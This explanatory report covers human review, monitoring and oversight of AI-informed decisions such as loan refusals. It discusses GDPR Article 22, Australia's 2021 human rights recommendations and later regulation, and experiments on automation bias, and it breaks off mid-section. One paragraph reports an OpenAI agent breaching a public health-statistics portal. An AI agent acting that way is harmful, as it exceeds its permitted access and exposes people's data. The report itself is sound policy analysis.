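# Human review, oversight and monitoring of AI-informed decisions in the private sector

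## What human review, oversight and monitoring mean

Human review, oversight and monitoring are ways for people to check decisions that organisations make with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies use AI to rank job applicants, refuse loans, approve or deny insured medical treatment, and decide which drivers may keep working. Some firms let a computer model make the decision alone, while others have an employee read the model's output and then decide. The term *AI-informed decision* covers both, so long as the decision has a legal effect on someone or affects them about as seriously. The narrower term *solely automated decision* covers only those that the firm makes without meaningful human involvement.

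Many laws and policies on AI-informed decisions call for human involvement, but it is often unclear at what stage. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that lawyers, computer scientists and psychologists use the same phrases for quite different arrangements. For instance, "human-in-the-loop" can mean a worker who labels examples to train a model, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

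### One lender, four places for a person

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications for personal loans each month and buys a scoring model from a software company. The software company is the *developer*, which builds or supplies the system, and the lender is the *deployer*, which uses it to make decisions. The model produces a score between 0 and 1,000 from an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and the lender rejects everyone who scores below 600.

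*Human involvement* is a person's part in a decision before it takes effect. For example, before a loan refusal goes out, a loan officer can see the applicant's score of 570, open the file, and either confirm the refusal or grant the loan.

A person can also re-examine a decision the lender has already made, which is called *human review*. This usually happens because the applicant complains. She points out, for example, that the missed payments on her record belong to somebody with the same name, and an employee reopens the file. The same officer may do both jobs, but they differ greatly for the applicant. By the time of the review she has gone without the money for some weeks, and people who never complain get no review.

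Neither job gives anyone a view of all 10,000 applications together. Somebody else has to check whether refusals have jumped in one age group or postcode, or how many approved borrowers default. *Monitoring* is the regular measurement of a system's inputs, outputs and effects once it is in use. *System-level oversight* is human responsibility for how the whole system performs, including the power to change it or switch it off. If an analyst charts the results every month but nobody with power over the cut-off reads the chart, the lender has monitoring but no system-level oversight. Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between reviewing individual decisions and overseeing the system in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*, written for the Australian Human Rights Commission.

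Several people may do the work at this level. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "systemic" oversight, where someone studies many outputs and retrains or redesigns the system, from "compliance" oversight, where someone enforces legal and contractual duties. It treats both as separate from the "real-time" correction of single outputs.

The lender's directors also choose whether to score applicants by machine at all. They might use the model for small loans but not mortgages, give officers wide freedom to depart from the score, or stop using the model.

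### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The vocabulary of humans and loops has a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. For AI in general, a common reference is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote for the EU's executive. A policy paper of the same day, the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives the group's three definitions:

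- *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- *Human-on-the-loop* means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors its operation.
- *Human-in-command* means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

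The officer who checks each refusal before it goes out is in the loop, the analyst with the monthly chart is on the loop, and the directors are in command. Review after a complaint has no label of its own. It is closest to "in command", because the expert group's description of that role includes making sure that someone can override the system's decisions. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), still uses these labels to explain how human intervention can vary with context and risk.

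The definition of human-in-the-loop came with a warning that such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". One reason is that reviewing every decision can take too much staff time. If 4,000 applications a month fall below the lender's cut-off and an officer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 670 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. At one minute each, a single part-timer can do it, and the lender can still say that a human checks every refusal. Checking everything is also dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

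Baum and Laux distinguish the arrangements more sharply, by what happens if the person does nothing. If the refusal waits until an officer approves it, the officer is a "gate". If the refusal goes out at midnight unless an officer stops it, the officer is a "switch". Baum and Laux argue that these roles differ in kind, because no refusal goes out until a gate acts, while a switch affects the outcome only by intervening. A well-known engineering scale of automation instead puts the two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second were just slightly more automated.

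Requiring a person to approve each decision does not guarantee oversight. An officer who must confirm every refusal, but does so without reading the file, is not overseeing those decisions. A trained person with the power to halt the system may protect applicants better, even without reviewing most refusals, but only if that person has time to monitor the system.

### Why the moment of entry matters in law

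If the lender operates in the EU, it must consider Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If an officer plays a real part in the decision before the refusal, the decision is not solely automated and the article does not apply.

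By contrast, human review after a decision is a remedy for the person affected. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on contract or consent, Article 22 requires it at least to let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

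Together these provisions give a lender an incentive to use the cheapest officer who counts, because involving an officer in the decision can free it from both the article and the duty to offer a review. The quality of the officer's involvement therefore matters a great deal. The UK's version of the law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, makes "meaningful human involvement" the test. For a review under the article, the EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 that the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds, according to *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, part of PANELFIT's data protection guidelines.

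The person who makes a decision sometimes works for a different company from the one that runs the model. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a risk that neither company would explain the automated decision to her. The agency would not have to because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not because it did not know how the score was calculated.

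According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to the earlier, automated steps even when a person makes the final decision.

According to the European Parliament's summary of newer EU law on consumer credit, consumers should have a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing. On that wording, consumers would keep this right even if an officer had already taken part in the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives 20 November 2026 as the implementation date.

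### What a review is for

People who call for human review tend to want several things from it. They want it to catch errors, such as missed payments that belong to someone with the same name. They want the person affected to be heard, because she may know things the data doesn't record, such as that she was ill last year but has since gone back to work. They also want an identifiable person or firm to have to defend the decision.

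A review process can easily serve one of these purposes without serving the others. An officer who rechecks every refusal against the credit file but never contacts the applicant may find many mistakes without giving anyone a hearing. An employee who listens to the applicant on the telephone may have no power to change the score or the outcome, so the applicant gets a hearing of sorts but the error remains. A lender may also print an officer's name on every refusal letter, which gives applicants someone to blame but doesn't make the decisions more accurate.

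The last arrangement can also be unfair to the officer. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this. In her comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Gaube and colleagues also warn of structures that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which leaves everybody else with an illusion of control.

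Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues that an officer must meet to catch errors. The officer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the case and the model to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (which rules out exhaustion), and want to do the job properly. A lender could easily meet one condition while failing another. For example, it might give an officer full authority to overturn refusals but show them only a score, which is not enough information to recognise a problem.

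### Automation bias and drift

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. As an example, TechDispatch cites a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Experiments on how well people correct algorithms in other kinds of decision vary in their methods and results. If the lender's officers accept a score mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whatever the procedure manual requires.

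One sign to look for is the *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that human reviewers reject or change, but it is hard to interpret by itself. A lender would see a rate close to zero if its model were excellent or if its loan officers had stopped opening the files.

*Drift* is a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, that makes a model less accurate. Suppose when the developer trained the lender's model, 5 in 100 borrowers with a score of 620 failed to repay. Rents and interest rates then rise, and two years later the figure is 9 in 100. The model still gives similar borrowers a score of 620, and the lender still approves them.

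An officer who handles one file at a time has little chance of noticing this, since each file looks much as it always did. Monitoring can detect it by comparing predicted with actual defaults. But the lender learns only whether approved borrowers repay, so the default figures may not show that a model has become too harsh. To check, the lender could approve a small random sample of people below the cut-off and see whether they repay. Successful complaints also provide some evidence, but the people who complain are unlikely to be typical of those who could have repaid.

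### Guidance, standards, certification and binding rules

Governments can tell the lender what good practice looks like in several ways, some more binding than others. *Guidance* is advice from a public or expert body, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. A *voluntary standard* is a specification that a firm may choose to meet, usually written by a standards organisation and precise enough to check. *Certification* is an outside body's confirmation that a firm or product meets a standard. A *binding rule* is a legal requirement that a regulator or court can enforce.

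Guidance might recommend that the lender give officers enough time to read each file. A standard could specify what officers must record when they depart from the score, and a certifier would inspect those records. Under a binding rule, the lender could face a penalty for failing to keep them.

The boundaries are less clear in practice, because advice often restates duties that exist elsewhere. The European Commission said the 2019 ethics guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations, but that many provisions of EU law already reflected one or more of their requirements, such as safety and the protection of personal data. A lender that ignored the guidelines could still breach the GDPR.

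## Australia's proposal for expert guidance, and what followed

In March 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission ended an inquiry into new technology with 38 recommendations. Recommendation 17 called on the federal government to engage an expert body to issue guidance for companies that use AI to make decisions about people. The guidance would cover good practice in human review, oversight and monitoring of those decisions. The body would also advise the government on how to encourage that practice through voluntary standards, certification schemes and government purchasing rules.

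The Commission wanted the government to try guidance and incentives first, rather than compel companies by law to offer human review. It accepted that there might be a case for such a law and that its own view might change. It went much further for government agencies, recommending a right to have an independent tribunal reconsider any of their AI-informed decisions.

### Good practice, as the Commission saw it

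Farthing and colleagues wrote in the Commission's report that it is good practice for a company to let a person affected by an AI-informed decision obtain a review by a human with "appropriate authority, skills and information". At the lender, that means an officer who can still grant the loan, understands what the score does and doesn't measure, and can see the whole file.

The review was meant to find and correct errors that had arisen through the use of AI, which could exclude errors in the underlying data. If a credit file wrongly lists a namesake's missed payments, for example, the mistake would distort a human officer's decision as easily as a model's output, so a strict reader could say that AI did not cause it. The Commission's wording also doesn't mention a hearing, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR lets people express their point of view.

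The Commission acknowledged that such reviews can be hard to provide. A reviewer often needs considerable technical knowledge about the kind of AI involved, and firms sometimes have to look for it elsewhere. A small lender that bought its model from a software company may well need outside help.

The Commission also wanted people to oversee the whole system during design and development, during testing in a controlled environment, and at regular intervals once it was in use. The report suggests judging the quality of human involvement by asking whether the AI makes the decision or only recommends one, whether a person can overturn it, what information that person receives, whether they are qualified to understand it, and how far people monitor and adjust the whole system. The chapter doesn't specify how often the regular checks should happen, how long a review should take or what override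 rate should concern a firm. The expert body would have had to work out these details.

### Submissions for and against a legal duty

The Commission had consulted on a discussion paper, and many respondents were deeply concerned about AI systems that made decisions with little or no supervision. They argued that human oversight was essential at all critical points, from design to monitoring. Civil society groups, academics and government bodies thought companies' oversight was often inadequate. Some thought a right of review by a human decision maker was the best way to involve people, and there was also support for audits of whole systems.

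Others opposed a general legal requirement. Submissions pointed out that human involvement does not necessarily improve a decision, and that people can bring their own prejudices to it. A loan officer who can override a score might, for example, do so more readily for applicants of a similar background. AI already outperforms people at some tasks, which makes it difficult to design oversight that improves the result.

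These doubts came from legal, regulatory and research bodies as well as from businesses that would have to pay for the reviewers. According to the report's notes, those who questioned whether humans improve decisions included Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the Actuaries Institute, the Law Council of Australia, the information and privacy regulator of New South Wales, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group. The Castan Centre for Human Rights Law raised the problem of human bias but also supported a right of review.

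The objection about bias is serious, but removing the reviewer does not remove human prejudice from the decision. The report gives the example of a bank that trains a home loan model on many years of decisions by staff who were prejudiced against women. The model can reproduce that prejudice in every case it handles, even if nobody at the bank still holds it. A firm can also guard against biased reviewers by recording each override with its reasons and comparing overrides across groups of applicants. The objection therefore seems to apply more to unrecorded discretion and to reviews that simply agree with the model than to human review in general.

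### Why the Commission stopped short of compulsion

The Commission gave three reasons for not making review compulsory:

- The law holds companies to account differently from government. People can challenge an agency's decision through administrative law, and private decisions have no equivalent system of review.
- Other legal protections already apply to companies. If an AI-informed decision involves unlawful discrimination, for instance, the person affected can go to a court or tribunal.
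- AI-informed decisions are extremely varied, their range could keep growing, and humans cannot make some of them more accurately without AI. It would be very difficult to legislate a specific form of review that suited them all.

The first reason describes the law but doesn't justify it. One could equally conclude that a lender's customers need a new right because they lack the one a benefits claimant has. The second reason depends on the customer being able to find out what happened. The Commission concedes in its own chapter on discrimination that, without reasons or an explanation, it can be difficult or even impossible to tell whether unlawful discrimination has occurred. A lender that refuses a loan by mistake may not have discriminated against anyone, so the applicant would need to rely on another law.

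The third reason is the most persuasive, but it is a stronger argument against a detailed rule than against any rule. Parliament could require a reviewer with suitable authority, skills and information, and leave the rest to guidance. Firms would then face some uncertainty about what was enough until a regulator or court decided.

Recommendation 17 also looks weaker alone than it did as part of the whole package. Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary*, list several measures that would have legally bound companies. A firm would have to notify people when it materially used AI in a decision affecting their legal or similarly significant rights. It would be presumed liable for its decisions, however it made them, unless it could show otherwise. If a company's technology kept it from obeying an order to produce information, the court or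 regulator could draw an adverse inference. A lender facing these rules would have had its own reasons to check its decisions, and could have used voluntary guidance to learn how.

### The proposed AI Safety Commissioner

The Commission preferred that a new AI Safety Commissioner write the guidance. Recommendation 22 describes the Commissioner as an independent statutory office, meaning one that Parliament creates by law. The Commissioner would help existing regulators build technical skills, monitor trends in the use of AI, advise policy makers, and issue guidance to government and companies on complying with laws and ethical requirements. These functions don't include the power to fine a company or order it to change a system, and enforcement would stay with the existing regulators.

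Under Recommendation 23, the office would be independent of government in its structure, operations and legal mandate, although the government could house it inside an existing body. It would have to consider the effects of AI on vulnerable and marginalised people, and would draw on a range of expertise, including through an advisory council. The government would provide all or most of its funding, which is normal for a statutory office, but a government that disliked the Commissioner's advice could cut the budget.

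### Voluntary guidance from 2022 to 2025

In December 2022 the Commission and the Actuaries Institute published guidance for insurers on AI and discrimination in pricing and underwriting. Insurers can use it to understand how federal discrimination laws apply when a model helps set premiums or decide whom to cover. The guidance is closer to Recommendation 18, that the government fund guidelines on discrimination law, than to Recommendation 17.

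The federal government gave broader advice in its 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The standard's ten "guardrails" for firms included testing systems and monitoring them after launch, making human control or intervention possible, and giving affected people a way to challenge outcomes. In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre, part of the federal industry department, updated the standard with its *Guidance for AI Adoption*. The update condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and addressed developers as well as deployers.

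Two of the six practices cover the same subject as Recommendation 17. In the longer version, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells firms to "ensure quality, reliability and protection through evaluation and monitoring of AI systems" under "Test and monitor", and to "integrate meaningful human oversight and control of AI" under "Maintain human control".

The Centre wants firms to match their oversight effort to the risk. It contrasts software that suggests when to reorder stock with tools that rank job applicants or make lending decisions, which can do far greater harm. Firms should treat a system as riskier if its output has a legal or significant effect on an individual, if the resulting harm would be hard to contest, or if it makes decisions without meaningful human oversight. The risk is also higher when a failure goes unnoticed for a long time. Less transparent systems tend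 to need more careful monitoring and human oversight, and the Centre warns that some may be inappropriate where the law requires a reason for a decision.

On its website, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre also advises firms to keep a register of their AI systems, investigate incidents, and make sure people understand when AI decisions affect them. The advice is voluntary, although causing much of the harm it describes could breach laws such as those on privacy, negligence or misleading conduct.

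### The guardrails, the institute and the new regulator

In 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed making ten guardrails compulsory for high-risk uses of AI. The government paused this work when it released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, according to Johnson's *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025). Johnson wrote that the pause gave business what it wanted. It also left companies relying on existing law, and a committee inquiry has been examining whether that law is adequate. The committee had to report by 30 November 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

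The government set up an AI Safety Institute rather than an AI Safety Commissioner, and planned for it to start work in early 2026. Hill (2025) described its task as monitoring and evaluating new AI technologies, sharing information about their risks, and working directly with regulators. These functions overlap with those the Commission proposed for the commissioner. But the institute is part of the industry department, without the separate legal mandate of a statutory office, and has concentrated on the most advanced AI. By July 2026 it had begun safety testing of such systems, started alignment research with the national science agency, and finished a project on the risks of multiple AI agents, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. In the same release, ministers promised a framework for automated decision-making, but only for federal agencies.

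The government took up compulsory rules again that month, when it announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, with legislation expected in early 2027.

In November the government added a plan for an AI safety regulator, after an agent built by OpenAI breached a public health-statistics portal. The regulator could penalise AI companies that broke mandatory safety and security obligations, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

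The title resembles the one the Commission proposed in 2021, but the role is quite different. The standards would apply to "frontier" AI companies, those with the most sophisticated models, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). On that description, the new regulator would not oversee a lender that scores applicants with a fairly simple bought-in model.

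### Disclosure of automated decisions from December 2026

Companies face a new legal duty under the Privacy Act, but it concerns disclosure. From 10 December 2026, an organisation that the Act covers must add information to its privacy policy if it uses a computer program and personal information in certain decisions. *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, from the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), sets out the test. The program must make the decision, or do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must also be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

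According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the policy must describe the kinds of personal information involved, the types of decision that the program makes alone, and the types that it substantially helps a human make. The lender would therefore have to disclose that it uses information such as income, debts and repayment history to decide on loans, and whether an officer takes part.

Adding an officer does not exempt the lender from this duty, although it might exempt the lender from Article 22 of the GDPR. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the requirements can cover ordinary software and can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, reads the regulator's guidance the same way.

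The duty is much lighter than the European one. Pinsent Masons point out that the reforms do not mandate human review. They also do not require the individual notice that the Commission recommended in 2021, so a refused applicant has to find the privacy policy, usually on the lender's website. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) reports that the OAIC aims to help people use rights of access or review that they have elsewhere, for instance under discrimination law or the General Insurance Code of Practice. That does little for someone who has no such right. The rules may change, since the government has been consulting on a second round of privacy reform and had released a draft bill by late November.

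### Who should write the guidance?

Recommendation 17 was for "an expert body" to write the guidance, with the AI Safety Commissioner given only as an example. An existing regulator, a government department, a professional body or a standards organisation could also write it. These bodies differ in expertise, accountability, enforcement powers and speed.

**Expertise.** Good guidance on human review requires knowledge of both the model and the decision. For lending, that means knowing how a credit score can go wrong, which documents a loan officer needs and how long they take to read. A central AI body is likely to know more about models, and a financial regulator more about lending. Actuaries know both the models and the decisions in insurance pricing unusually well, but many other decisions have no profession so close to the model. A standards organisation can bring different specialists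 together if they or their employers can spare the time.

People with the technical skills are also scarce. After the November announcement, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the capable professionals were in the government's plan. The shortage would get worse if every regulator tried to hire its own team, which is a good argument for the Commission's proposal of a central body that lends its experts to regulators.

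A government department may lack independence because it answers to a minister, whose priorities may include getting companies to use more AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre opens its guidance with the government's commitment to helping industry adopt AI responsibly, and suggests that good governance lets firms "more confidently experiment and take risks". The guidance also warns that AI may be inappropriate in some contexts, so it is not purely promotional. Still, a body whose job is to help industry adopt AI responsibly would find it awkward to tell a lender to stop using a profitable model.

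A professional body has a different problem, because many of its members work for the firms it advises. The Actuaries Institute had itself questioned whether human involvement improves decisions. It may have been right, but the Commission, its partner on the insurance guidance, had other interests. An independent statutory office would be the best protected of these bodies, except that it would depend on public money.

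A company has more reason to follow advice from an organisation that can penalise it. OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December that it had used its new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time. The Australian Human Rights Commission can issue guidelines on discrimination law and also investigates and conciliates complaints. A professional body may be able to discipline an actuary but not the insurer, and a published standard is binding only if a law or contract requires compliance with it.

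But a regulator can only explain existing law. The OAIC can tell the lender what to put in its privacy policy, but the new duty gives it no basis for insisting that an officer spend ten minutes on each file. The UK's data protection regulator can say more about the officer, because the statute there makes meaningful human involvement the test. An adviser without powers to punish also has some merit, because a lender that suspects its officers are approving everything may be more willing to ask it for help.

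Departments can act quickly, and the industry department replaced its 2024 standard the following year. But firms that had organised their procedures around ten guardrails then had to fit them to six practices, though the Centre supplied a table matching the two.

The OAIC took longer. The amending law received assent on 10 December 2024, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making*. The OAIC asked for views in May 2026 in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), and published its material on 30 September with *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). Companies therefore had about ten weeks to use the material before the duty began. Creating a new institution has been slower still, with almost five years between the Commission's report and the planned start of the AI Safety Institute, which is not the independent office the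 Commission wanted.

On balance, existing regulators seem best placed to write guidance on the decisions they already oversee, with a central body providing technical help and keeping their advice consistent. Without that body, a bank that lends, sells insurance and hires staff could receive three different definitions of a competent reviewer. This arrangement is fairly close to what Recommendation 22 proposed. But Australian companies have no general duty of human review for even a well-chosen regulator to interpret, so a lender could agree with the guidance without changing its practices.

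## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct algorithms

Policies that add human review to AI-informed decisions usually assume that the reviewer will catch at least some of the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption on recruiters, bankers, radiologists, child-welfare workers and people recruited online. The results are mostly discouraging, but reviewers have done better in a few settings, which give some idea of what a company should copy.

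### How good a reviewer has to be

A reviewer can correct a model's errors but can also overturn its correct decisions. Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. A loan officer checks them all and fixes 30% of the errors, or 150. The officer also overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which creates 190 new errors. The lender ends up with 540 errors, 40 more than if nobody had checked.

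More generally, let p be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its correct outputs that they spoil. If every error costs the same, the error rate after review is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f. This is lower than p only if

pc > (1 − p)f

The left side is the share of all decisions that reviewers change from wrong to right, and the right side is the share they change from right to wrong. So review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The officer in the example made 340 overrides, of which 150, or 44%, were correct.

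The condition is harder to meet when the model is accurate, because most of the decisions reviewers could overturn are correct. At an error rate of 5%, correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so the officer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The table keeps the officer's performance the same (c = 30%, f = 2%) and changes only the model.

| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
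|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 160 | 1,560 |

With this officer, review reduces errors only when the model gets more than 6.25% of decisions wrong. The most accurate model still leaves the fewest errors, with or without review, so this threshold doesn't justify buying a worse one.

Errors aren't always equally bad. Suppose all 10,000 decisions are refusals, and the lender regards a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a bad loan. Fixing 150 wrongful refusals then outweighs making 190 bad loans. The formula leaves out the cost of the officer's time.

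The two rates also depend on the officer's attitude to the model. Automation bias lowers both. If an officer confirms every output, c and f are zero and accuracy does not change. An officer who distrusts the model overrides it more often, which tends to raise both rates. If an officer overrides at random, the two rates are equal, and accuracy falls whenever the model is right more than half the time.

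### An experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose between pairs of applicants, some with AI advice and some without (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

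The applicants were 528 members of the public who, in February 2023, added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also played a game in which they were lent 100 units of experimental money, worth about €4.30. The loan grew to 300 units, and they could pay back as much or as little as they liked.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

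That summer, each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the 1,411 participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The AI showed each applicant's overall grade and a grade for each characteristic it used. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

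Most participants made little use of the advice. Even when the AI's advice favored one applicant by the widest margin, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they rated the two as equally fair despite the warning.

Overriding the AI cost bankers and recruiters money. Without AI, bankers got back an average of 109 units for every 100 they lent, about the same as if they had chosen at random. With the generic AI they got back 110, but would have got back 120 by always following its advice. Recruiters with the generic AI hired people who completed 60 sums on average, against 65 if they had followed its advice. Users of the fair AI would also have done better by following its advice, though by a smaller margin in hiring.

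The gap might be narrower with new applicants. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set aside a separate group of applicants to test the models. The models may therefore look better than they were.

Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women. According to the conference paper, the generic AI reversed it, so that participants as a whole discriminated against women. The full report's summary gives the same result, but its detailed analysis shows that the generic AI reduced the bias against men overall and produced a bias against women only among male participants.

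Both accounts agree that the generic, unfair AI made participants less likely to choose Italian applicants. The fair AI ignored nationality but did not reduce German participants' bias against Italian applicants. Participants favoured the types of applicant they had said they preferred to about the same extent with AI as without it.

Participants in the experiment rejected much of the advice, so this isn't a simple case of automation bias, but the discriminatory advice still affected the outcome. A company that saw its recruiters overrule an AI system this often might wrongly conclude that their independent judgment was keeping the system's discrimination under control.

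The experiment's main weakness as a guide to real review is that participants saw only the characteristics that the models could use, so they could not discover that the AI was missing something. A real recruiter can phone a former employer, and a loan officer can ask for a payslip. The tasks were also rather artificial, although the 13 participants whom the researchers later interviewed saw the relevance to their work.

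In interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and would put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. This suggests a problem that better information would not solve. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

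### What the averages say

Before the JRC published its results, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, it measured each difference in standard deviations, which are based on how much results vary between participants.

People with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by an average of 0.23. The first figure is relevant to a firm deciding whether to give its loan officers a model. If the firm is instead deciding whether to add an officer to a model, it needs to compare the two together with the model alone, as the second figure does when the model is the better of the two.

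The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One experiment included a task that the AI did better than people and one that it did worse. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. For every 100 reviews, people therefore replaced about four more correct AI answers with wrong ones than they corrected. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so errors fell from 27 in 100 with the AI alone to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

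A follow-up in October 2026 found much the same with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from a fairly small subset of experiments that also measured the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

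Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Neither result shows that explanations help reviewers outperform the AI alone, which a lender would want to know before paying for them.

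The average is also a poor guide to any particular workplace, because results varied enormously. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, point out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Their interviews with 17 software developers give little reason to think that checking is more thorough in practice. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight of their AI agents, and some treated passing a test as a guarantee that the code was correct.

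### How people respond to wrong advice

An average over many cases can hide how reviewers perform when the AI is wrong, which is when their review matters most. In the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned earlier, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

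In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking labels suggested by an AI system were less likely to correct them when doing so took extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment of this kind with 2,784 participants and reports that people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors.

If a loan officer can confirm an algorithm's refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, more wrong refusals will probably go through. Yet a lender needs written reasons to find out whether officers override fairly. It could reduce the imbalance by asking for a short reason for every override and every confirmation, or at least for a random sample of confirmations.

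### Child-welfare workers who resisted wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a technical fault at a public agency. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm. The fault, which was discovered later, fed the tool some incorrect data, so staff saw wrong scores in some cases.

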